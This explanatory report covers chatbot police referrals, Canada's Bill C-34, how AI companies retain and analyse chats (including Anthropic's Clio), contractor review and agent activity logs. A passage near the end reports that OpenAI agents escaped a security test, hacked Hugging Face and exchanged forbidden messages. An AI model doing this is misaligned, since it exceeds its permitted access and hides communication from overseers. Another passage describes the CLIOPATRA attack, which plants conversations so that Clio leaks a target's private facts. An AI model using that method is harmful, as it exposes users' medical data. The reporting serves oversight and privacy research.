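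Some users would also stop talking openly to ChatGPT. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns of self-censorship and of police review of private chats. People who want help with troubling violent thoughts they have no wish to act on would lose the most. Those planning violence could move to an unmonitored chatbot, such as an open-weight model on their own computer. If enough of them did, a lower threshold would increase false referrals without increasing true ones.

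We don't know how many people would react like this or how many attacks a lower threshold would prevent. The police outcomes in the table above would help estimate the number of attacks prevented. Until OpenAI publishes them, the case for its present test rests mainly on one terrible failure to report and a few arrests.

OpenAI also has more options than it did in June 2025, when the reviewers apparently saw none between banning a user and calling the police. It could ask a second team to decide borderline cases, keep watching for a banned user's return, or notify a contact whom the user has chosen. Where a referral is necessary, a crisis team with mental-health training may be a better recipient than the police, if the area has one. Each of these options lets the company respond to a worrying conversation without assuming that the user is planning a murder.

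### Anthropic's referrals

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reported users to the police. It reported two conversations with its chatbot Claude within six weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). In one of them, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa mainly criticizes Anthropic for not having published a threshold for either referral.

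ChatGPT has far more users, and OpenAI's figure of more than 200 cases is its own count for a whole quarter, so Anthropic's two known cases don't show that it is more reluctant to call the police. The difference in published criteria is more informative. OpenAI's test is vague, but users can at least read it and critics can dispute it. Any company would report a threat to its own staff, so the case involving the chief executive is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a threat to a stranger.

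### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada may soon force chatbot companies to disclose such criteria under Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would ban under-16s from having social media accounts. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, says it would also be among the first Canadian laws to place safety duties directly on chatbot operators.

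The bill covers publicly accessible chatbots that hold human-like conversations and can be used to simulate a lasting relationship, such as friendship or therapy. ChatGPT would almost certainly fit this definition, although regulations still have to determine which services the duties apply to. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s Bill C-34* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out what operators would have to do:

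- They must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, such as incitement to violence.
- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service. The service has to be available at that moment and staffed by people.
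- They must reduce the risk of certain behaviour by the chatbot, including posing as a human or a licensed professional, encouraging violence or self-harm, and fostering emotional attachment in ways that may cut users off from other people or reality.

A company that breaks the rules could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater.

The bill doesn't appear to require companies to call the police. In its announcement, the Government of Canada (2026) says they must be transparent about their reporting thresholds in crisis situations. According to Epoch Times, section 58(1) requires operators to disclose in their safety plans any criteria they have for referring conversations about serious violence to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. A company with no criteria could in principle say so, but few would want to after Tumbler Ridge, so the duty to disclose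 will probably push companies towards making referrals.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian legal charity, argues that the bill's measures, including monitoring and crisis duties for chatbots, unjustifiably limit rights to privacy and free expression. An Epoch Times article, which the charity also published, interprets the crisis duty as a duty to refer conversations to outside services, perhaps including the police. McCarthy Tétrault describes a narrower provision, under which the chatbot refers the user to the service and nobody has to pass on the conversation.

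The crisis duty could intrude fairly little on privacy, because the chatbot can recognise a statement about suicide and show a helpline without any employee reading the chat. The intrusion is greater when the company stores the flag, has staff review it or reports the user. False flags would mostly be a nuisance, although people might learn to ignore the helpline messages if they appeared often.

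The government had to examine the bill against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the country's constitution. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Charter Statement tabled on 19 October, lists the section 8 protection from unreasonable search and seizure among the rights that the bill engages. A law that authorises a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. The Charter also permits reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them in a free and democratic society. The statement is expressly not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional.

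On that test, the duties to interrupt a chat and to publish thresholds are fairly easy to defend, because neither gives anyone's messages to the state. Referrals to police are harder to assess, because Section 8 protects people against the state, and OpenAI currently decides for itself whom to report. The more the law or a regulator shapes that decision, the stronger the argument that the company is searching conversations on the state's behalf. Referrals also raise a free expression problem, because the Charter protects fiction and angry talk but not threats of violence, and software has trouble telling them apart.

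Other critics want the bill to be more precise. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, by arcanistzed, calls the chatbot provisions too narrow and too vague. Schuler (2026) reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the digital-rights group OpenMedia asked the parliamentary committee studying the bill to make companies assess how much their safety measures limit users' privacy and expression. OpenMedia's testimony wasn't about police referrals, but such an assessment would be useful for them, because a company would have to estimate how many innocent people a lower reporting threshold would affect.

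Safety advocates mostly regard the bill as a start. Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness depends on the details (*Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants Canada to go further by addressing chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, according to rdnewsNOW (2026). That tendency is also relevant to violence, since a chatbot that agrees with an angry user may make the anger worse long before any reviewer sees a flag.

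By 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left. MediaPolicy's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expects the committee to turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the minister responsible, Marc Miller, will largely decide which ones pass. He has cited Tumbler Ridge in support of the bill, but the main disputes concern the age limit and the definition of hate speech, not the chatbot duties.

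Even if the bill passes quickly, users may wait a long time to learn when a chatbot company will report them. The safety plans would go to a Digital Safety Commission that doesn't exist yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP as saying that the government estimates the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to get its members and issue rules or guidance.

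## How AI companies store, read and analyse conversations

After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI could give police the shooter's second ChatGPT account only because it had kept the data. But any safeguard that relies on storing data also creates a risk that the data will be used in harmful ways later.

Chatbot conversations are unusually personal. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances.

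### Why monitoring needs stored conversations

A classifier can check each message as it arrives and block it without storing anything, but it will miss misuse that shows up only across many messages. For example, an attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this example to justify storage, and adds that state espionage and data-extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

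Some misuse is visible only when conversations from different accounts are compared. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic found a large group of accounts all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

Investigations can also start long after the relevant conversations took place. OpenAI banned the shooter's first account about eight months before the attack, so if its conversations had been deleted after 30 days, they would have been gone by then. That is a good reason to keep flagged conversations longer than others, but a weaker reason to keep everyone's, because a company would have to store a huge number of harmless chats for years to keep the few its classifiers missed.

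### What three companies keep

The table compares the main rules. The entries for OpenAI and Google are rules that those companies published in 2025 and may have changed since. Anthropic's come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for business customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 or 36 |
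| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days on business accounts | 30 days | 72 hours with chat history switched off |
| Copies used to improve the models | Up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows it | Can outlast deletion once separated from the account | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Flagged chats | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days if needed for security | No general period |
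| Safety scores | Up to 7 years | No general period | No general period |
| Business customers who connect through the programming interface (API) | 30 days | 30 days | 55 days |
| No-storage agreements | Available, except for the strongest models | Available to approved customers | Available to some cloud customers |

For most people, safety rules add little to the data a company holds, because the company already stores the chat histories that users keep. The rules matter for chats that a user has deleted, for business data that would otherwise be deleted, and above all for flagged chats.

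Anthropic is the most specific about how long it keeps flagged chats. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes the company's use of automated detection and human review but gives no time limit for keeping flagged content.

Anthropic can keep a score that marks a conversation as suspicious for up to seven years, but it can delete the conversation itself after two. Once the conversation is deleted, neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether the score was right, which is a problem for anyone wrongly flagged. Deleting the score along with the text would avoid this. Anthropic would find it somewhat harder to recognise repeat offenders, but a score that nobody can verify is poor evidence against them.

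False flags can also cause companies to keep people's data. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, possibly because these contain so much personal information. Under the current rules, such a mistake could lead Anthropic to keep a person's address and employment history for two years after they deleted the chat. Anthropic published the finding in 2024 and may well have fixed this error since.

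An older Anthropic policy, *Data input controls and audit*, also allowed the company to train its safety models on flagged chats even if the user hadn't agreed to training. This could make the classifiers more accurate, but it means the people they wrongly flag contribute more of their data than most users.

### Compulsory storage for the strongest models

Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may want an AI company to store nothing. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has not offered this option for what it calls Mythos-class models, or for later models with similar capabilities. For these models, it keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days, on its own platform and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers who don't accept this can still use Anthropic's other models without storage.

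Anthropic argues that it has to look for patterns of misuse because these models are much more capable, including at tasks useful to attackers. By default, none of its staff can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, for example if an automated system has flagged it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them.

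On the EDPS's checklist, this intrusion is wide because it covers every user of the model, but limited because it lasts only a month and involves few readers. The log of reviewers' access is a real safeguard, because it is otherwise almost impossible for a customer to detect improper reading. A court applying the necessity test would want to know how many attacks Anthropic would miss without storage and whether a week would be enough instead of 30 days, but the public explanation gives no estimate of either.

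### How Clio summarises conversations

Stored conversations are only useful if someone or something reads them, and no company could employ enough people to read millions a day. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which Claude does the reading and staff see only descriptions of large groups of chats. It has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. An ordinary research run works like this:

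1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations. A small Claude model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted, with an instruction to leave out private information.
2. A second program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm (k-means) groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
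4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, which staff can explore on a map.

In a test on public data, Clio put a user's question about how to create a father character in a modified version of Minecraft into a cluster called "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". An analyst would see the cluster's title and size, but not the question.

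Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful subjects, partly because Claude was evasive about them. The researchers also checked summaries of 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were in summaries of long conversations, which left out some topics and tended to focus on the more harmful requests.

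Clio's developers tested its privacy protections by running 5,000 real conversations through it and having a model rate how identifiable the people in them were. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, which they defined broadly enough to include facts about a village of 100 people. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final cluster descriptions contained any private information.

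That result is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the paper assumes when it estimates costs, the test covered only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. The rating model had scored 98% on a separate set of examples, but if it can't recognise some kind of leak, both the test and an audit by a similar model will miss it.

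### What changes when Clio serves enforcement

The privacy results apply only to research runs. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the final audit and the minimum cluster size, which would hide a ring of three accounts. It can also link the results to individual accounts, which it must identify in order to ban them. A small number of authorised staff can see these results and read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on clusters alone.

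Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that staff have no access to raw conversations and that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. A user could easily miss that this is true of research, whereas the purpose of enforcement is to find specific individuals.

Even research runs can inform enforcement. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), if a run reveals a category of people seeking help with something prohibited, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the aggregated result to its Safeguards team. The team can use the result to decide where to look for misuse, although it doesn't identify the users.

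Enforcement runs can also benefit innocent users by revealing wrongful flags. Correcting these means fewer harmless chats are kept for two years. Anthropic compared Clio's clusters with the flags from its other classifiers and found that those classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and ordinary programming questions about networks. The classifiers had also missed violations, including translations of sexually explicit text, and had flagged only 31% of conversations in one cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes.

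Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it can't replace the monitoring of individual users. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is not useful for a single case of extreme misuse. One person planning a shooting would be lost in a large cluster or be in a cluster below the minimum size. To find that person, a company has to examine conversations one user at a time, as OpenAI does before it refers anyone to the police.

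### Outside tests of the method

In 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies with Clio, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts, and Anthropic's staff checked every description first. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This finding is of public interest, and outsiders could hardly have obtained it without such a tool or access to private chats.

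The pilot also showed that when nobody reads the conversations, it is hard to tell when the tool has described them wrongly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each, however trivial. Cluster descriptions also sometimes "assume the worst", partly because Clio's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. Estimates of misuse based on such clusters are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

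To test the privacy of the published results, Anthropic gave them to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Although this didn't breach anyone's privacy, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially as a result.

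*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) assumes a more active attacker and so reaches a much less reassuring conclusion. The attacker plants conversations written so that Clio groups them with the target's chat and includes a private fact about the target in its description of the group. The researchers tested the attack on a copy of Clio on their own computers, not on Anthropic's system. The targets were 100 invented medical chats, mixed with about 1,000 real chats from a public dataset.

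The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom. When Claude models ran the copy, the best version of the attack named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for an educated guess without Clio's output. Other companies' models leaked more. The attack rarely worked among 100,000 chats, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. A version that answered only when highly confident named the disease for 2% of targets but was right every time. A model-based audit failed to detect major leaks.

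Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack far too difficult to be worthwhile. It doesn't announce which period a study covers until afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and most planted conversations wouldn't end up in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn enough about a study in advance, and that the audit at Imperial College didn't cover this case.

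The experiment at 100,000 chats supports Anthropic's view that nobody could extract private facts about users in bulk. It doesn't rule out an attack by someone determined to expose one person, such as a politician or a former partner, and that attacker would need to succeed only once. Another system, URANIA, offers formal privacy guarantees, which don't depend on a model detecting every private detail. Tamkin and colleagues say that such guarantees are difficult to apply to Clio because it produces rich written descriptions. Giving up some of that richness seems reasonable for results that a company publishes, but the case for doing so is weaker for results that a few employees see inside the company.

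### The court order to keep deleted chats

None of these techniques protects the original conversations, which remain on the company's servers until it deletes them. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

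The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, most paid versions and ordinary API customers. OpenAI no longer had to keep new data after 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already preserved. In November the court told OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

While the order was in force, Altman said on a podcast that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce users' most sensitive conversations, and he called this "very screwed up" (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*). OpenAI had its own interest in resisting the publishers, but his objection is sound, because millions of people who had no part in the copyright dispute lost the ability to delete what they had written.

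The publishers also had a legitimate interest, because a defendant shouldn't be able to let evidence disappear. An early sample of chats with the names removed might have served that interest while affecting far fewer people.

The order didn't affect API customers with no-storage agreements, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Anthropic's customers give up this protection when they accept 30 days of storage for its strongest models. Anthropic's promise to delete has an exception for legal duties, so a similar order could require it to keep their data for several months or more.

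### Government requests

Governments ask for stored conversations more and more often. The table compares the two latest half-years that OpenAI has reported.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as names and payments | 224 | 620 | 2.8 times |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 146 | 1.9 times |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 | 2.8 times |

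ChatGPT already had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so user growth explains little of this. More likely, investigators have learned that a suspect's chats can be as revealing as their search history.

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to about two-thirds of the requests for account details, 62 of the 75 requests for content and one of the ten emergency requests. It disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to the content requests. It reports American national-security requests separately and only as a range, from 0 to 249.

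These numbers are tiny for a service of this size, and a request for content normally requires a search warrant or similar order, so most users have little to fear at present. But the police can obtain any conversation that still exists, so each extra month of retention extends the period they can search. They can obtain a conversation kept because it was wrongly flagged as easily as any other.

### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

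*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some in full. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. One person who works with the material doubted that users "would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing their chats.

This work improves the product rather than monitoring misuse. The contractors judge how well ChatGPT answered, whereas the reviewers who handle flagged chats judge whether a user has broken the rules or is dangerous. The two overlap a little, because some contractors teach ChatGPT to flatter users less and not to present itself as human, and lawsuits blame an earlier model's flattery for several suicides. This training makes ChatGPT safer for users in general, but OpenAI could do it without reading the chats of people who never agreed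 to that, by asking for volunteers or paying people to hold test conversations.

A safety reviewer normally opens a chat because something in it was flagged, while a contractor may read one in which nothing is wrong. This difference matters for proportionality because a user may accept review of flagged chats to help prevent violence without accepting that contractors read ordinary ones.

OpenAI hides usernames from the contractors and uses Privacy Filter to remove personal information. It admits that sensitive details can still get through, and says in its description of the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may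 live. A neighbour may be able to recognise someone from a rare illness and a home town.

Other companies also have people read chats. Anthropic told Cox that it has people review chats to improve its models. It does this only with chats from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and it removes account identifiers first. Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats.

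OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users about the practice, and pointed to a help page only after he published his article. This could be a legal problem in the EU, where the Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company must tell people who will receive their data when it collects the data, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. Removing usernames would therefore not excuse OpenAI from telling users about the contractors.

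Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action in the United States. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of them without users' consent. The outcome may depend largely on whether a court thinks a help page that few people read is enough to obtain that consent.

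## Activity logs of AI systems that also record workers

Employers keep records of what AI agents do in case they need to find out later what went wrong, much as AI companies keep their customers' chats. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by opening files, running programs and sending messages. An employee usually gives the agent its instructions and checks its work, so a log of what the agent did also records what the employee did.

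### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor how it works; their purposes do not include rating staff.

The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. That log must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must decide which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't require the log to contain the text of prompts or the names of employees, so the amount of worker data depends largely on how the provider designs the log.

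Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers have the same duty under paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both rules apply unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

Even a sparse log can reveal a lot about the person who oversees the system. In a benefits office where software flags suspicious claims, the log might show that a case handler cleared 40 flags in two minutes. An auditor would want to know this, because the handler can't have read the claims, but the employer could also use the same record as evidence in a disciplinary hearing.

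Most coding agents are not high-risk, since Annex III doesn't list software development. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that the logging duties don't automatically cover a tool that developers use to build another product. An employer who logs such an agent does so by choice, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply.

### A developer's log

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a standard format for agent logs. In their invented example, a developer whose email address begins with "ada" asks a coding agent to limit how fast other programs can send orders to her company's system. The table shows some of the log entries.

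| Time | Event | What it shows about the agent | What it shows about Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:51:02 | Ada sends her prompt | The task it received | When she started and how she explains a task |
| 08:51:10 | The agent opens the company's guidelines | That it looked up the rules | Little |
| 08:51:18 | The agent starts writing a new file | Which tool changed which file | Which project she is working on |
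| 08:52:01 | The agent reports that it has finished | What it said it had done | When she could start checking its work |
| 09:10:44 | The finished code is saved | The result of the work | That the task took just under 20 minutes |

A separate signed record names Ada as both the owner of the work and its reviewer. Each entry is there for a good safety reason. If the new code later blocks real customers, an investigator can see what Ada asked for, whether the agent read the guidelines, and whether a person checked the result.

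Without collecting anything new, Ada's employer could run a program on a few months of such logs to work out when she sends her first and last prompt each day, how long she pauses, how many attempts a task takes her and how often she has to correct an instruction. Her questions would also show what she doesn't know.

These figures could easily mislead. A 15-minute gap may mean that Ada was reading the code carefully, as her employer should want. In another of Kainan and Hershman's examples, the agent works on a remote machine without human review, but the record still lists Ada as the owner. If that agent ran at night, a careless report would show her working at 3 a.m., and the agent's mistakes could count as hers.

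A log doesn't always need to name an employee. In the same paper's customer-service example, an agent takes 17 seconds to refuse a refund under the company's 14-day policy, and the record lists a team address as the owner. If an employee had used the agent to draft replies, the log could have shown how long she spent on each customer and how often she changed the drafts.

### Three uses of one log

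An employer can use Ada's log to investigate an AI failure, look for an insider threat or rate her performance. An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, for example to steal customer data. Kainan and Hershman argue that companies now have to treat AI agents as insider threats too. If an agent uses Ada's account, a security alert about the agent may at first look like an alert about Ada.

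| Use | Question | Need for Ada's name | Likely class under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating a failure | Which instruction, model or tool caused the error? | Rare | Not high-risk |
| Detecting an insider threat | Did someone take data without a work reason? | Only if an alert looks serious | Not high-risk if the software is used exclusively to protect company assets |
| Rating the employee | How much does she produce, and how good is it? | Always | High-risk if an AI system does the rating |

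The software's purpose usually shifts because someone wants to use existing logs in a new way. For example, a manager asks the security team for a weekly count of prompts per developer. The software's purpose was to oversee agents, and now it is also to monitor staff, without anyone installing new software.

Setting up such a report takes little skill. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring a company's communications. The resulting design would collect emails, Slack messages and document revision histories, look for negative moods and hints of resignation, and send human resources a weekly dashboard. Ordinary office software can already do some of this. Privacy International's *WFH* found features in Office 365 that can let employers see all communications and activity on Microsoft's services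 without employees' knowledge.

### What the employer would have to change

An AI system becomes high-risk under the AI Act once it evaluates a worker from her activity logs. The same applies to an anti-theft camera that a warehouse starts using to appraise its workers. The employer must then meet a deployer's duties, and probably a provider's too if the employer itself changed the system's purpose.

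The Act covers only AI systems, so it arguably does not apply when a manager evaluates workers by sorting a spreadsheet of prompt counts by hand. The effect on Ada could be the same, but only the GDPR and employment law would protect her.

The GDPR applies in both cases. An employer may reuse personal data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the workers consent, or a law permits it. Consent is rarely valid at work, since few employees feel free to refuse. An employer who told staff that the logs were for investigating AI failures would have trouble arguing that appraisal is a compatible purpose. The employer could announce both purposes from the start, but would then have to show that appraisal needs such detailed data.

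### Amazon's warehouse scanners

The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, examined this question in a case about Amazon's French warehouses, where each worker carries a scanner that records every item they store, pick or pack. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that Amazon used the scans to manage stock and orders in real time, and also to plan shifts, train workers and assess them every week.

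In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million, partly over unrelated faults in its video surveillance. It accepted that Amazon needed scanners, but considered three indicators illegal:

- The "Stow Machine Gun" indicator flagged an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- The "idle time" indicator flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
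- The "latency" indicator flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL thought that workers might have to justify even a very short pause. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data and individual statistics for 31 days. It said that supervisors needed only real-time data and a selection of totals, such as weekly ones, to coach workers or move them between tasks, and that weekly statistics for each worker were enough for appraisals.

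Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* reports that Amazon called the conclusions "factually incorrect" and appealed. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court accepted all three indicators. It found that the 1.25-second rule served to detect storage errors and didn't force anyone to work faster, and that the idle-time indicator ignored short pauses. It accepted the latency indicator because it covered only the time around scheduled breaks.

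The court upheld the finding on storage because Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days for any of its purposes, including performance evaluation. The court called this "serious negligence". An employer in France can therefore measure work quite closely if each measurement has a clear purpose, but it can't keep all the results for a month without showing why it needs them.

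This is in tension with the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. If software that rates warehouse workers is a high-risk AI system, its deployer must keep the logs about six times as long as Amazon kept its indicators. The exception for data-protection law should prevent a direct conflict. A sensible reading is that the employer keeps a record of how the system worked, such as its version, settings and errors, and deletes detailed data about individuals much sooner. But a worker who wants to challenge a bad rating may need those details. No court has had to settle this yet, because the duty doesn't apply until 2027.

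### Stress and performance

Research gives little support to the claim that monitoring makes people work better, which employers often use to justify it. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2022 meta-analysis, led by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, that combined studies of more than 23,000 people in laboratories, call centres, offices and police patrols. The analysis found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but monitoring of any type tended to increase stress. The psychologist Cornelius König reached a similar conclusion about performance in a 2025 review. He thinks workers may try harder at first but then get used to being watched.

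Monitoring can have real effects in both directions that average out to zero. A 2020 study found that electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily driving limits but more likely to crash. An Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves.

A 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork suggests that how monitoring decisions are explained matters as much as the software. When the platform let top performers turn off monitoring without saying why, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It didn't fall when they learned they had earned this option through good work.

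The evidence on stress is more consistent, though much of it comes from surveys. In a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, those who felt watched reported more pressure and less autonomy. LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You* reports that more than two-thirds of American workers are subject to electronic monitoring, and that more intensive monitoring is associated with anxiety, working at unsafe speeds and serious injury. This may be partly because employers monitor dangerous jobs more closely.

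Managers who rely on metrics can also punish good work. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a clinic pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose managers tracked her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Many of her patients had chronic illnesses and she often needed an interpreter, but a count of minutes doesn't include these facts.

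None of these studies covers AI agents' logs. These logs may affect workers less than a camera does, because people tend to forget about them. But if prompts counted towards appraisals, a developer would have a reason not to ask the agent basic questions, and perhaps not to report a mistake she and the agent had made together. The log would then make the AI system harder to oversee.

### The case for full logs

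Safety researchers want detailed logs because an agent's result doesn't show how the agent reached it. A company can ask a human programmer why she made a change, but Kainan and Hershman point out that there is nobody to ask once an agent's session ends. Repeating the request doesn't help much, since the agent may take a different path.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they weren't supposed to share, which nobody could have learned from the damage alone. METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,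 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

*AgentSpy* (2026) argues that even a complete transcript from an agent leaves out what the programs it starts actually do, and proposes recording their activity and network traffic at the level of the operating system. On a laptop that Ada also uses for everything else, a badly configured recorder could capture much more of her day. If the agent runs in a separate environment, the recorder can avoid capturing the rest of her work.

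Employers may also need activity logs to show a customer or regulator that a person reviewed a change, or to find all the code that a faulty tool modified. A full log can also protect employees. If an agent deletes a database, the employee using it can use the log to prove that she never told it to.

These arguments justify keeping a detailed record of the agent, but not using it to appraise workers. The transcripts in the Hugging Face incident could be complete without exposing any employee's working day, because the agents were taking part in a test rather than helping someone with their work. Detailed logging conflicts most with workers' privacy when a person and an agent share a session, because the person's prompt is then both the most likely explanation of a failure and the most personal part of the log.

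### Limiting what the logs reveal about workers

An employer can let its security team read an AI system's activity logs without giving managers or human resources access. Someone also has to be able to check who opened the logs. In Amazon's warehouses, several people shared one account for the video surveillance software, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, noted that this made it harder to trace who had viewed the images. Access by outside companies needs limits too. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers recorded 121 instances of nine monitoring platforms sending workers' data to other companies, including Meta.

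The employer can delete logs of ordinary sessions after a few weeks and keep only those that belong to an incident, but some failures come to light months later. Kainan and Hershman's signed record partly solves this because it survives when the employer deletes the log. It shows which model and tools the agent used, who owned the work and whether anyone reviewed it, though it can't restore the deleted prompts. However, it also contains Ada's email address and the start and end times, so the employer can still see how fast she worked after deleting the log.

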